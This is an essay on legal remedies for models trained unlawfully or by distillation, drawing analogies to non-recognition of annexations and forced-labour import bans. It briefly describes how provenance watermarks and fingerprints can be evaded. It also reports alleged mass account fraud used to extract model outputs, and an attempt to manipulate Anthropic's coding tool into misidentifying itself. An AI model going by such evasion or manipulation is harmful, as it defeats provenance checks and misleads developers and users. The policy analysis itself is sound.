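2. The claimant shows that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. The later developer may have started from the first model's weights, merged them with another model's, distilled the first model, or relied on its outputs for a material part of the training data.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
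4. The developer can rebut the presumption in two ways. It can produce records showing that the model has an independent and lawful origin, or it can show that it has removed the taint by retraining from scratch or by verified unlearning.
5. If the developer fails, the court chooses from remedies of rising severity. These start with injunctions against the affected parts of the model, including head-start bans, and continue through royalties and loss of profits to destruction in exceptional cases.

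American patent law already has a similar presumption. If a defendant probably used a patented process to make its goods, and the patent owner can't find out how they were made, the defendant may have to prove that it used a different process. An AI developer's training logs are at least as hard for outsiders to see as a manufacturer's process.

Requiring a court ruling before refusal protects developers from rumours, but it can delay refusal for years. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020 and was still defending its victory on appeal in 2026. AI companies can release many generations of models in six years.

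Under this rule, taint also doesn't weaken over successive generations of models. A court would compare each model with its immediate predecessor, and a model derived from a tainted successor would be tainted too. Suppose each generation takes half of its training data from the one before, and half is enough for a court to presume taint. By the fifth generation after the original, only about 3% of the training data (0.5^5) traces back to the original through every generation in between, yet the court would still presume taint. The narrower remedies could soften the result, but the presumption starts to resemble the "no bad bytes" rule that Wilf-Townsend criticised.

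### Do Lemley's factors fail for these models?

Mukherjee and Chang argue that all three of Lemley's factors become unworkable when models train on other models' outputs. Automated pipelines spread decisions across so many people and programs that nobody can identify the wrongdoer's intention. Infringement becomes nearly impossible to detect in a late-generation model, and nobody can say how much one unlawful input contributed to a system with thousands of uses.

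The argument about intention seems overstated. A developer can have intentions even if its model has none, and somebody at the company chose which model to distil. A developer that bought a synthetic dataset from a broker might not know its origin, but a court could ask what checks the developer made, as European privacy regulators do. Mukherjee and Chang themselves let courts consider culpability when choosing a remedy.

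Under Lemley's test, difficulty of detection is a reason for broader remedies, so a nearly undetectable violation strengthens the case for extending them to later models.

Detection may also be more feasible than they suggest. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words in a model's output. The experimenters had a watermarked model continue 40,000 short passages, then trained a different model on those continuations. The second model's own text carried the watermark. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for whether two models are related. The test needs only ordinary text responses from the suspect model but more detailed access to the source model, which a regulator holding the laboratory's weights would have.

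A determined violator could exploit the limits of these methods. A watermark helps only if the first developer put one in. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that rewriting the first model's outputs before training on them, or training the second model further, weakens its test. *Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade it. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that methods based on similar outputs are not always reliable, and *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calls reliable identification "far from trivial" once a developer has modified the model.

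In *WoE Wrote It?*, the detector also wrongly flagged models trained on unwatermarked text, slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time. Suppose a regulator tested 1,000 models, 20 of which came from the unlawful model. Even at exactly 1%, the test would wrongly flag about 10 models, so at least about a third of its flags would be wrong. A flag would therefore justify asking a developer for its records, but not banning its model.

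Mukherjee and Chang's strongest point is that contribution is hard to measure in a general-purpose model, and they are right. But their own rule requires courts to measure something similar, because a court can't decide whether one model is "principally derived" from another without judging how much the first depends on the second. Their rule does change who loses when the evidence is unclear. That is an improvement, and a court could combine it with Lemley's factors.

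### Can unlearning cure the wrong?

Utsunomiya and colleagues reject unlearning, one of the ways Mukherjee and Chang would let developers remove taint. They assume for the sake of argument that unlearning works perfectly, so that the model responds to every prompt as if its developer had retrained it without the unlawful data. Even then, they argue, the developer remains liable, because the infringement was complete when the developer copied the data.

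They also point out that unlearning doesn't remove the head start a developer gained by, for example, using pirated books to reach the market a year early.

Their argument is convincing about liability, at least where the original copying was unlawful. But a developer can remain liable for that copying even when institutions no longer have a reason to refuse the product. Someone who builds a house without a permit may owe a fine even if the house later passes inspection, but the city doesn't have to demolish it. Likewise, if a model perfectly unlearned the stolen data, a hospital using the model would get answers that no longer benefit from that data. The developer would still have its head start and the data's owners would still have lost licence fees, but a court could address both by ordering payment or a temporary ban.

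Utsunomiya and colleagues also argue that a filtered model may still be an infringing copy, because someone could extract the original text from its weights. This is a good objection to filters and imperfect unlearning, but it applies less well under their assumption of perfect unlearning, where no prompt could extract anything that a clean model wouldn't also produce.

They recommend that developers save frequent checkpoints (copies of the model during training) and, instead of unlearning, retrain from the last one saved before the unlawful data came in. This could work for the laboratory too, even though it has no unlawful data to unlearn. If the limit was 10^24 FLOP and the run used 10^26, a checkpoint saved 1% of the way through would be within the limit. It would probably be worse than a model planned for that much compute, but the regulator could run it without using anything from the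 unlawful part of the run. It might also provide some evidence of whether a lawful model would have proposed the same drug.

### Four products of one model

Suppose a law extended Mukherjee and Chang's rule to oversized training runs, and a laboratory trained a model in such a run. The laboratory could then copy the model, distill it into a successor, and use it to design a drug and prove a theorem.

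| Product | Can it do what the model did? | Lemley's factors | Mukherjee and Chang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Yes | Favour a ban, since the copier added nothing | Presumes taint |
| Distilled successor | Partly | Depend on what its developer knew and added | Presumes taint, which the developer can rebut |
| Drug design | No | Favour payment over a ban | Unclear |
| Proved theorem | No | Favour leaving it alone | Probably doesn't apply |

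A copy is the easiest case. Whatever justifies locking away the original weights justifies locking away the copy, whoever holds it.

Extending refusal matters most for a distilled successor, whose own training run might be well within the limit. If institutions accepted it for that reason, a laboratory could secretly train an enormous model, distil it into a smaller one, delete the original and sell the smaller one as lawful. The limit would then barely affect what the laboratory could sell. A presumption of taint closes this loophole while still letting an honest developer show that its model came from somewhere else.

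The drug can't design other drugs, so accepting it doesn't put the unlawful model's abilities back into use. Mukherjee and Chang say that selling a tainted model's "outputs" should be grounds for legal action, which, read literally, could include selling a drug design. But most of their proposal concerns models and training data, and they would have courts consider the public interest before issuing a permanent injunction. The public interest would weigh strongly against banning an effective treatment.

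A theorem is even harder to refuse than a drug because its validity doesn't depend on trusting the laboratory. If the model proves one, mathematicians can check the proof themselves, and software can verify it if someone writes it in a formal language. A drug needs years of trials, and even then patients have to trust whoever ran them.

It would also be nearly impossible to refuse a published theorem consistently. Mathematicians who had read the proof couldn't forget it, and they would have to avoid every later result that relied on it. An engineer might use one of those results without having heard of the laboratory. Mukherjee and Chang's rule expressly gives no protection to ideas, which clearly include theorems.

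Refusing to use the theorem would also take little from the laboratory, which probably can't charge anyone for it. The laboratory may care more about prestige, which institutions can withhold while still using the theorem. A journal could publish the proof with a plain account of the unlawful training run, while prize committees declined to honour the laboratory.

Trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Once a secret becomes public, anyone else may use it, even while a head-start injunction keeps the person who stole it out of the market.

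## What does the non-recognition of unlawful states and annexations show?

International law, like trade secret law, can penalise a wrongdoer without penalising everyone else. Under a policy that lawyers call non-recognition, governments treat an unlawfully created situation as having no legal effect. When a state seizes territory, other governments refuse to accept that it owns the land, but they usually accept the marriage certificates its officials issue, since rejecting those would mostly hurt the people who live there.

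Two old maxims conflict here. *Ex injuria jus non oritur* means that no right arises from a wrong, so a burglar doesn't own what he steals. *Ex factis jus oritur* means that law arises from facts. Hahlo's *The Privy Council and the Gentle Revolution* explains the second maxim using the German jurist Georg Jellinek's phrase, the "normative force of the factual". If a usurper governs a country and people obey his laws, judges there end up applying those laws. Many governments that everyone now accepts as lawful began with a revolution or a coup. India seized Goa from Portugal in 1961, and Portugal accepted the loss in 1974.

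A developer who releases an unlawful model and waits for hospitals to depend on it is betting that facts will make law.

### From Manchuria to Article 41

Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931. The following January, the US Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation or treaty brought about by violating the Pact of Paris, the 1928 agreement in which states had renounced war. In March 1932, after Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria called Manchukuo, the League of Nations endorsed this "Stimson doctrine".

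The modern version of the rule is Article 41 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter* reproduces the article with the Commission's commentary. Article 41 applies when a state grossly or systematically breaches a peremptory norm, one of the few rules that no state may opt out of, such as the bans on aggression and slavery. Other states must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it.

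The ban on recognition covers acts that only imply recognition. When Iraq announced a "comprehensive and eternal merger" with Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council told states to avoid any dealing that others might interpret as indirect recognition. The ban on assistance goes further, because a state can help maintain an unlawful regime without saying anything about its legality. This ban also continues after the breach is over, for as long as the situation the breach created lasts.

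The victim can't waive these duties, since the breach concerns every state. A similar rule would make sense for a limit on AI training. A laboratory that broke the limit might pay its main competitor to drop a complaint, but others were exposed to the risk too.

Acknowledging a fact doesn't count as approving of it. In 2020, an arbitral tribunal hearing a case between Ukraine and Russia found that UN resolutions on Crimea did not stop it from recognising that a dispute over the peninsula existed. By the same reasoning, a journal could publish a study of an unlawful model without treating the model as lawful.

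However, Article 41 wouldn't cover the laboratory in the drug case, because a limit on computation is far from being a peremptory norm and the article binds states, not hospitals. Countries that wanted non-recognition to support an AI treaty would have to write it into the treaty, then pass national laws extending it to their own institutions.

### The Namibia exception

South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, from 1920 under a mandate from the League of Nations. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed and kept imposing apartheid there. The Security Council declared its presence illegal in 1970 and asked for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences. The International Court of Justice (1971) held by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to leave. By 11 votes to 4, it held that UN members had to treat the occupation as illegal and avoid supporting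 it.

The court said this meant that states could not make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, or send consuls there. They also had to avoid economic dealings with South Africa over Namibia that "may entrench its authority over the Territory".

But the court added that non-recognition should not deprive the people of Namibia of the advantages of international cooperation. South Africa's official acts there were invalid, except for those such as registering births, deaths and marriages, which other states could ignore "only to the detriment of the inhabitants". The court also said that humanitarian treaties might have to continue. D'Aloia (2024) notes in *Les juges nationaux et la CourEDH comme juges internes* that legal scholars call this the Namibia exception.

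South Africa lost its rights over Namibia but kept its responsibilities there. The court held that physical control of a territory makes a state liable for what it does there, even if the state has no title to it. An AI developer could likewise lose its patent on a drug and still have to compensate patients the drug harmed.

It is less clear how far the exception extends beyond registering births. Judge Federico de Castro would have accepted the rights of private people, including marriages, entries in the land register and the judgments of civil courts. He contrasted these with dealings in public property and concessions, such as a right to mine. *Separate opinion of Judge Dillard* put more weight on good faith. Dillard thought that innocent third parties could acquire rights from an illegal regime, because otherwise nobody could rely on ordinary transactions. He would even have allowed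 other governments to work directly with South Africa during a famine or cholera epidemic in Namibia.

De Castro's and Dillard's approaches could lead to different results for AI. Suppose the laboratory sold a drug company an exclusive licence to make the drug before anyone knew about the illegal training run. The licence looks like one of de Castro's concessions, because the laboratory sold a right it had gained through the breach. Dillard would presumably ask whether the company had acted in good faith. Neither approach would require patients to stop taking the drug.

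### How far the exception grew in northern Cyprus

Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, and in 1983 the north declared itself the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus (TRNC), which only Turkey recognises. The TRNC's constitution claimed, without compensation, land that Greek Cypriots had left behind. In *Loizidou v Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights refused to treat that provision as valid, so Titina Loizidou still owned her land.

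People normally have to try local courts before they can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Cyprus v. Turkey* (2001), the Cypriot government argued that Greek Cypriots in the north should be exempt because an illegal regime, the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus (TRNC), had set up the courts there. The European Court disagreed. "Life goes on in the territory", it wrote, and people there would be worse off without courts. They therefore had to use any local remedy that offered a reasonable chance of success. The judges insisted that this did not legitimise the TRNC "in any way". They also saw a contradiction in Cyprus's position, since it blamed Turkey for failing to provide remedies while insisting that any remedy Turkey provided would be void.

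In *Demopoulos v Turkey* (2010), the court applied this reasoning to land. The north had created a commission that could offer Greek Cypriot owners compensation, an exchange of property or, in some cases, the return of their land. The court held that owners had to apply to the commission before bringing a case to the court. According to the court's summary, reposted in Antibaro's *Η απόφαση του ΕΔΑΔ για το περιουσιακό ζήτημα στην Κύπρο*, people need day-to-day protection of their rights until the occupation ends. The court also thought that, some 35 years after the owners had left, it would be arbitrary to order Turkey to return the land in every case.

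The court had now extended an exception that began with birth certificates to the land Turkey had seized. It had practical reasons, because many owners would otherwise have kept waiting for a political settlement that might never come. Still, the passage of time had helped the party in possession. Institutions that accept an unlawful AI system only for urgent medical needs should expect pressure to accept it for other uses later.

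Courts have been stricter when accepting something from the north would have meant relying on its officials. Britain had imported citrus fruit and potatoes with origin and plant-health certificates from the TRNC. In *Anastasiou* (1994), the European Court of Justice held that importing countries could not accept these certificates, because the system depends on trust and cooperation between the authorities on each side. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal upheld the British government's refusal to allow direct flights to northern Cyprus. The flights would have made life easier for people there, but they would have infringed the Republic of Cyprus's right to decide which of its airports were open.

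The ruling on certificates suggests that a hospital shouldn't accept a laboratory's own certificate that its secretly trained model is safe to run. The hospital could still accept a drug developed with that model if an independent regulator had tested the drug.

### Rhodesia and the courts

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government, led by Ian Smith, declared independence in November 1965 to avoid majority rule. Britain dismissed Smith's ministers and declared any laws made under the new constitution void. But the British governor told judges, police and citizens to carry on with their normal tasks, which they could hardly do without obeying some instructions from Smith's government.

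The authorities were already holding Daniel Madzimbamuto, an African nationalist, without trial under emergency regulations. When the lawful state of emergency expired in February 1966, the Smith government extended it and kept him in prison. His wife challenged the detention, and in 1968 the case, *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*, reached the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British colonies.

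The Privy Council held, by four votes to one, that the detention was illegal. The majority accepted that a successful revolution can eventually create a lawful government, but held that this had not happened in Rhodesia because Britain was still trying to regain control. Parliament had also removed the colony's power to make laws, and judges could not restore part of it merely because the country needed some laws to function.

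Lord Pearce, who dissented, would have upheld acts of the illegal government if they were reasonably required for the ordinary running of the country, did not impair citizens' rights under the lawful constitution, and did not directly help the usurpers or go against the lawful government's policy. American courts had used similar tests after the Civil War. They treated marriages, property transfers and ordinary court judgments in the Confederate states as valid, but not acts that supported the rebellion.

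Lord Pearce's test seems sensible, but he applied it generously. He thought the detention passed, partly because the lawful government would probably have detained Madzimbamuto anyway. This reasoning is much like the inevitable discovery rule in evidence law. But imprisoning a political opponent without trial is very different from registering a birth, and it plausibly helped the Smith government stay in power. A test based on what a country "reasonably requires" can excuse a lot if the people applying it sympathise with the regime or just want to avoid trouble.

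The ruling did not free Madzimbamuto. Later in 1968, Rhodesia's highest court declared that the Smith government was now the only lawful one and that the Privy Council's judgment did not bind it. Hahlo called the judgment "meaningless in terms of realities". He also found it hard to imagine a British court refusing to recognise a Rhodesian divorce because the Smith government had appointed the judge.

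An English court did that in *Adams v Adams* (1970). Auburn's *De Facto Officials and "Usurpers"* contrasts this case with the New Zealand case *Bilang v Rigg* (1971). Frederick Williams had worked for an insurance company in Bulawayo, Rhodesia, and his estate was due $5,150 from its life assurance scheme. The Rhodesian official who had authorised someone to administer the estate owed his job to one of Smith's ministers. The New Zealand court accepted the official's act anyway, because British law had not expressly declared it void.

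The New Zealand decision was better. Refusing to recognize the divorce left a couple unsure whether they were still married and did the Smith government no harm, so it could hardly have deterred anyone.

Lord Pearce also said that accepting even an ordinary act of a rebel government may strengthen it during the rebellion but may be harmless after the rebellion has failed. The American courts were in the second position because the Confederacy had already lost. The hospitals in the drug case are too, because a court has dissolved the laboratory. They would have more reason to worry if the laboratory were still running its unlawful model.

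### How much does non-recognition achieve?

The Baltic states are the most encouraging example. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. The United States refused to recognise the annexation, froze the three countries' assets to keep them out of Soviet hands, and let their diplomats keep working for half a century. Most Western governments also withheld formal recognition, though Sweden accepted the annexation and Australia briefly did so in the 1970s.

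When Soviet rule ended in 1991, the three Baltic countries could say that they were restoring their old states, not founding new ones. That strengthened their legal position, but it also hurt some people. Estonia and Latvia gave citizenship automatically to pre-war citizens and their descendants, while several hundred thousand people who had moved there under Soviet rule, or whose parents had, were left to apply for it.

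Other cases are less encouraging.

| Territory | Period of unlawful control | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Manchukuo | 1932–1945 | Soviet invasion and Japan's defeat |
| Ethiopia under Italy | 1936–1941 | British and Ethiopian forces |
| Baltic states under the Soviet Union | 1940–1991, interrupted by German occupation | Independence movements and the Soviet collapse |
| Rhodesia | 1965–1979 | Guerrilla war, sanctions and negotiation |
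| Namibia | 1966–1990 | War and negotiation |
| Kuwait under Iraq | 1990–1991 | A military coalition |
| Northern Cyprus | Since 1974 | It continues |

Non-recognition doesn't seem to have ended any of these situations on its own. The International Court of Justice didn't expect it to, and described declaring a situation illegal as only a necessary first step towards ending it. The table can't show whether non-recognition discouraged other governments from seizing territory. Conquest has become rarer since 1945, but nuclear weapons, trade and American power could also explain this.

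Non-recognition can last a long time because it requires little of governments, as when the United States kept a few elderly Baltic diplomats on its official list. Governments tend to abandon it when they want something from the party in control. Britain recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1938 because it hoped for better relations with Mussolini. Australia recognised Indonesia's annexation of East Timor, and in 1989 signed a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil under the sea between them. An AI developer with a much better model than anyone else's would be in a similar bargaining position, since governments might accept its ownership of the model in return for access.

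The International Court of Justice returned to these duties in July 2024, in an advisory opinion on Israel's occupation of the Palestinian territories. It found by 11 votes to 4 that Israel's continued presence there was unlawful, and by 12 votes to 3 that all states must neither recognise the situation as legal nor help to maintain it. It told states to distinguish between Israel and the occupied territory in their dealings, and to avoid trade that might entrench the occupation.

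The opinion isn't binding, and its practical effect has been limited so far. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly demanded that Israel withdraw within twelve months, but Israel did not. A few states, including Slovenia and Spain, banned goods from Israeli settlements in response to the occupation. In September 2025 Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state, which both denies Israel's claim to the land and supports the Palestinian claim.

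Institutions could copy the distinction between Israel and the occupied territory when dealing with a large AI company. A health service might keep buying the company's lawful products while refusing anything to do with the unlawful model. This would be hard to police, since revenue from the lawful products could fund the unlawful model.

### Denying ownership without denying the benefit

Institutions could apply the Namibia exception to the drug by letting patients keep it while denying the laboratory ownership, status and influence. Courts could refuse to enforce the laboratory's patent, and governments could keep its executives off the committees that write AI rules, just as states withdrew their consuls from Namibia.

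The people of Namibia were the victims of the occupation, so refusing to register their children's births would have wronged them a second time. The patients aren't victims in the same way, though they belong to the public that bore the risk of the training run. Their claim rests mainly on need, so it is strong when they have no other treatment. A company that wants to use an unlawful model to cut its translation costs has a much weaker claim.

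Denying ownership can also benefit unexpected parties. In *Upright v Mercury Business Machines* (1961), an American company accepted a delivery of typewriters from an East German state enterprise, then argued that it didn't have to pay because the United States didn't recognise East Germany. A New York court rejected this defence. If nobody can enforce the laboratory's patent, rival drug companies may make money from a discovery they did nothing to produce. That is tolerable if competition lowers the price for patients, but less so if one of them takes over the market.

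How well this deters violators depends on why they break the rule, as with other forms of refusal. South Africa didn't occupy Namibia to register births, so the exception gave it very little of what it wanted. Suppose that losing the patent would take away 70% of the gain for the drug company in the earlier example. With the earlier figures, the breach is then worth 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) − 10 = $55 million, still less than the $60 million from obeying the rule, so the company is deterred. But the charity in the earlier example only wanted patients to have the drug, so it loses nothing when a court refuses to enforce the patent. Its breach is worth $90 million, and it goes ahead.

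### When using a system strengthens its maker

Registering a birth gave South Africa almost no additional power, but using an AI system may help its developer a great deal. A hospital that rents an unlawfully developed model pays the developer and may supply data that the developer can use to improve the model. It may also reorganise its work around the model until it can't easily stop using it. In that case, the hospital can't accept the benefit without giving the developer some influence.

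American courts faced a version of this problem after the Civil War. In *Thorington v. Smith* (1868), the Supreme Court enforced a promise to pay for land in Confederate banknotes, because people in Alabama had had little choice but to use them. In *Sprott v. United States* (1874), it rejected a claim from a man who had bought cotton from the Confederate government. The Confederacy sold cotton to pay for the war, so his purchase had helped fund it. A patient who takes the drug after the laboratory has lost its patent is like the people who used the banknotes. A company that rents the model directly from the violator is more like the man who bought the cotton.

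Some cases fall between the two. Hahlo describes how Britain asked German courts to seize banknotes that a German firm had printed for the Smith government's central bank. A Frankfurt court apparently thought it had to give effect to measures needed for normal administration. Shopkeepers in Rhodesia needed banknotes, but the government also needed them to pay its soldiers. An unlawful AI model that managed a country's hospital records and also earned most of its developer's income would raise the same difficulty.

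Small decisions can also add up. When one clinic uses the model to read X-rays, the developer gains very little and the patients may gain a lot. But if a thousand clinics use it, a regulator that later wants to shut the model down will have to explain to the public why their scans are late. Each clinic could reasonably say that its use made no difference. Assessing each use separately would therefore miss the problem, and somebody would have to limit total use or require clinics to keep another system ready.

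Denying status also does little to a violator that doesn't need it, such as the state in the earlier example that wants AI for military advantage. Japan's army controlled Manchukuo, so Japan could run it for 13 years with very little recognition.

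## Do import bans and sanctions on tainted goods work, and could they work for AI?

The 1941 US oil embargo hurt Japan far more than non-recognition had, but Japan went to war instead of withdrawing. Governments that want to put material pressure on a violator usually restrict trade. Most sanctions apply to a named person, company or country, but some rules apply to the goods themselves, so even a buyer who did nothing wrong has to refuse them, as a hospital might have to refuse the drug.

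### Rules that follow the goods

A 1930 American law bans imports made with forced labour. Until Congress repealed it in 2016, a large exception let such goods in if American producers couldn't meet demand, and customs officials issued only a few dozen orders under the ban in that time. A health service that accepted drugs developed with tainted AI only when it had no alternative would be making a similar exception, which might cover nearly every such drug it wanted to buy.

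The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in effect since June 2022, went further by reversing the burden of proof. It concerns Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the authorities have put Uyghurs and other minorities into coercive labour programmes. US customs presumes that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on an official list. An importer can overcome the presumption with "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody was forced to work. Most importers instead try to show that their goods contain nothing from Xinjiang.

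The Act has no minimum threshold, so customs can stop a whole solar panel assembled in Malaysia if it contains a little Xinjiang silicon. Similarly, one unlawful document is enough to rule out a whole model under the "no bad bytes" rule. The European Union's own ban, which applies from December 2027, is less strict. European authorities will have to prove forced labour themselves, and if a product is critical to the EU's economy, they can order a company to withhold it instead of destroying it, much like locking a model's weights away.

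General Prohibition Ten, a rule in American export controls, goes even further. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, transport, service or use a controlled item if they know that somebody has broken the export rules in connection with it, or is about to. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. A warehouse owner who had no part in smuggling a chip can therefore break the rule if they keep storing it after learning that it was smuggled.

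In May 2025 the US Commerce Department applied this rule to AI hardware. It said that the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips were likely designed or made with American technology, so Huawei had probably needed an American licence to make them. It warned that anyone using the chips risked breaking General Prohibition Ten. The department first announced that using them "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, then removed those words. It said it wouldn't pursue people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

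China's Commerce Ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company with offices in both countries could be penalized either for using the chips or for refusing them. Chinese developers have kept using them.

General Prohibition Ten doesn't clearly extend to an AI model trained on such a chip, because the developer uses the chip but a person who downloads the finished model does not. American export rules also generally exempt published software and technology, so they probably don't cover a model that anyone can download.

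### How often do sanctions work?

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Their 1990 edition found 40 successes in 115 cases. The 2007 edition, written with Barbara Oegg, found 70 in 204, or 34%. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the demand was modest, but only 21% of the time when the aim was to stop a military adventure.

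In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five, about 4% of all the cases. He attributed 18 of the others to force. In eight more he found no evidence that the target had given in, six were trade disputes that he didn't count as sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. Elliott replied that Pape required sanctions to succeed by themselves, when governments nearly always combine them with other kinds of pressure. That is a reasonable defence of sanctions as one tool among several. But hospitals and journals can't use force, so Pape's stricter test is probably the better guide to what their refusal could achieve alone.

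Neither count measures deterrence directly, since both cover only whether the target changed its behaviour after the sanctions began. If a threat of sanctions works, there may be no sanctions to count. Daniel Drezner argued that much successful economic pressure happens at the threat stage, so the 34% could understate how well sanctions would deter the next developer, though it is hard to say by how much. Most of the cases also involve governments, which can often shift the harm onto their citizens, while a company that loses its customers has to bear the loss itself.

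### Where the refused goods go

By mid-2025, US customs had stopped more than 16,000 shipments under the Uyghur Act, worth about $3.7 billion, and had turned away roughly 10,000 of them. By value, more of the stopped goods came from Malaysia and Vietnam than directly from China, so officials were evidently tracing materials through other countries. The $3.7 billion is small compared with the roughly $440 billion of goods that the United States imported from China in 2024. But like Nardulli's count of excluded evidence, it doesn't capture deterrence, because it leaves out goods that importers decided not to bring in.

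Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University found clearer signs that companies in the solar industry had responded. Xinjiang's share of the world's polysilicon, the raw material of most solar panels, fell from about 45% in 2020 to 35% in 2022. But much of the response was diversion. Several large manufacturers had set up one supply chain without Xinjiang materials for American customers and kept another for everyone else. World production was also growing so fast that Xinjiang probably made more polysilicon in 2022 than in 2020.

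Cotton is a less encouraging case. In 2024 Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir reported chemical tests on 822 garments and shoes from American and international retailers. They found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19%, and more than half of those items had labels that named only the United States as the cotton's origin. Applied DNA sells this kind of testing, so it had an interest in finding a problem, but the result fits official figures showing that Xinjiang's cotton harvest rose from about 5.1 million tonnes in 2021 to 5.7 million in 2024.

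These figures can't show what would have happened without the Act, because tariffs, the pandemic and Chinese subsidies affected the same industries in the same years. But they suggest that a single large market can change what its suppliers ship to it much more easily than it can reduce what the violator produces.

### The distillation dispute

The dispute over distillation is the AI case that most resembles tainted goods. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged some 16 million messages with its Claude models, apparently to collect training data for competitors, according to *对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

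On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is central to how they develop AI. The companies allegedly got around regional blocks by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

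The agencies say that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. But they also made at least one apparent mistake. They date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the American models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the dates as printed still can't be right.

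Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. Learning from that model isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. In July the ministry had said that many American companies trained on the outputs of Chinese models. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, add that the agencies provided no evidence.

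The agencies' assertions are more detailed than Chen and Li allow, but an outsider can't verify them without the underlying account records. The Reuters review is more useful in this respect because it drew on the Chinese side's own academic papers, patents, company disclosures and job advertisements. It seems very likely that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale, but it is far less certain how much distillation has contributed to each company's models.

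The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "legitimate and useful" and object to how these companies got access, so the ministry's point about neutrality doesn't answer the main complaint.

### Breaking a contract and breaking the law

The big American AI companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. If a customer does so anyway, the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. American law doesn't explicitly forbid distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Hansen (2026) acknowledges this in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, while arguing for sanctions against the practice.

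Using fake identities and evading access controls might break laws against fraud or computer misuse. But American prosecutors can seldom reach defendants in China, and 虎嗅网 notes that a trade secrets case would require proof that particular outputs gave the competitor its abilities. A developer could also buy the outputs from a broker without ever agreeing to the terms itself, though it might know that the broker had broken them.

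A legislature would limit training computation to protect the public, and the limit would apply to everyone. A company writes its own terms of use, though, and it would like fewer competitors and can change the terms whenever it likes. If breaking those terms were enough to make a model tainted, each AI company could decide which of its rivals' products hospitals had to turn down. Mass fraud is a better reason for refusal, because nobody can claim to have thought it was allowed.

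The main bill on the subject, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was introduced in April as H.R. 8283. It counts unauthorised extraction as a "model extraction attack" even when the extraction only violates terms against training other models. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites critics who want Congress to make the definition require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against every company it accuses.

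### What has Washington done about the models?

As of early December 2026, the United States had restricted some government use of Chinese models but had not banned them for everyone else.

| Measure | Effect on Chinese AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act | Bars the Defense Department from using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI, and requires intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek | Law |
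| Senate version of the 2027 defence bill | Would extend the Defense Department's ban to models derived from Chinese ones | Not yet law |
| China FIREWALL Act | Would bar all federal agencies from using Chinese models, or software built on them | Introduced in October |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Would allow sanctions on companies that distil without permission | Approved by a House committee in April |
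| Entity List | Would make suppliers get a licence before exporting to DeepSeek | Approved by officials, then held back |

The existing bans are about security and national origin, so they are weak precedents for refusing a model because of how its developer made it. A DeepSeek model would be banned even if it had been trained without distilling American models. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the Defense Department's ban also covers AI from Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for research and some national security work.

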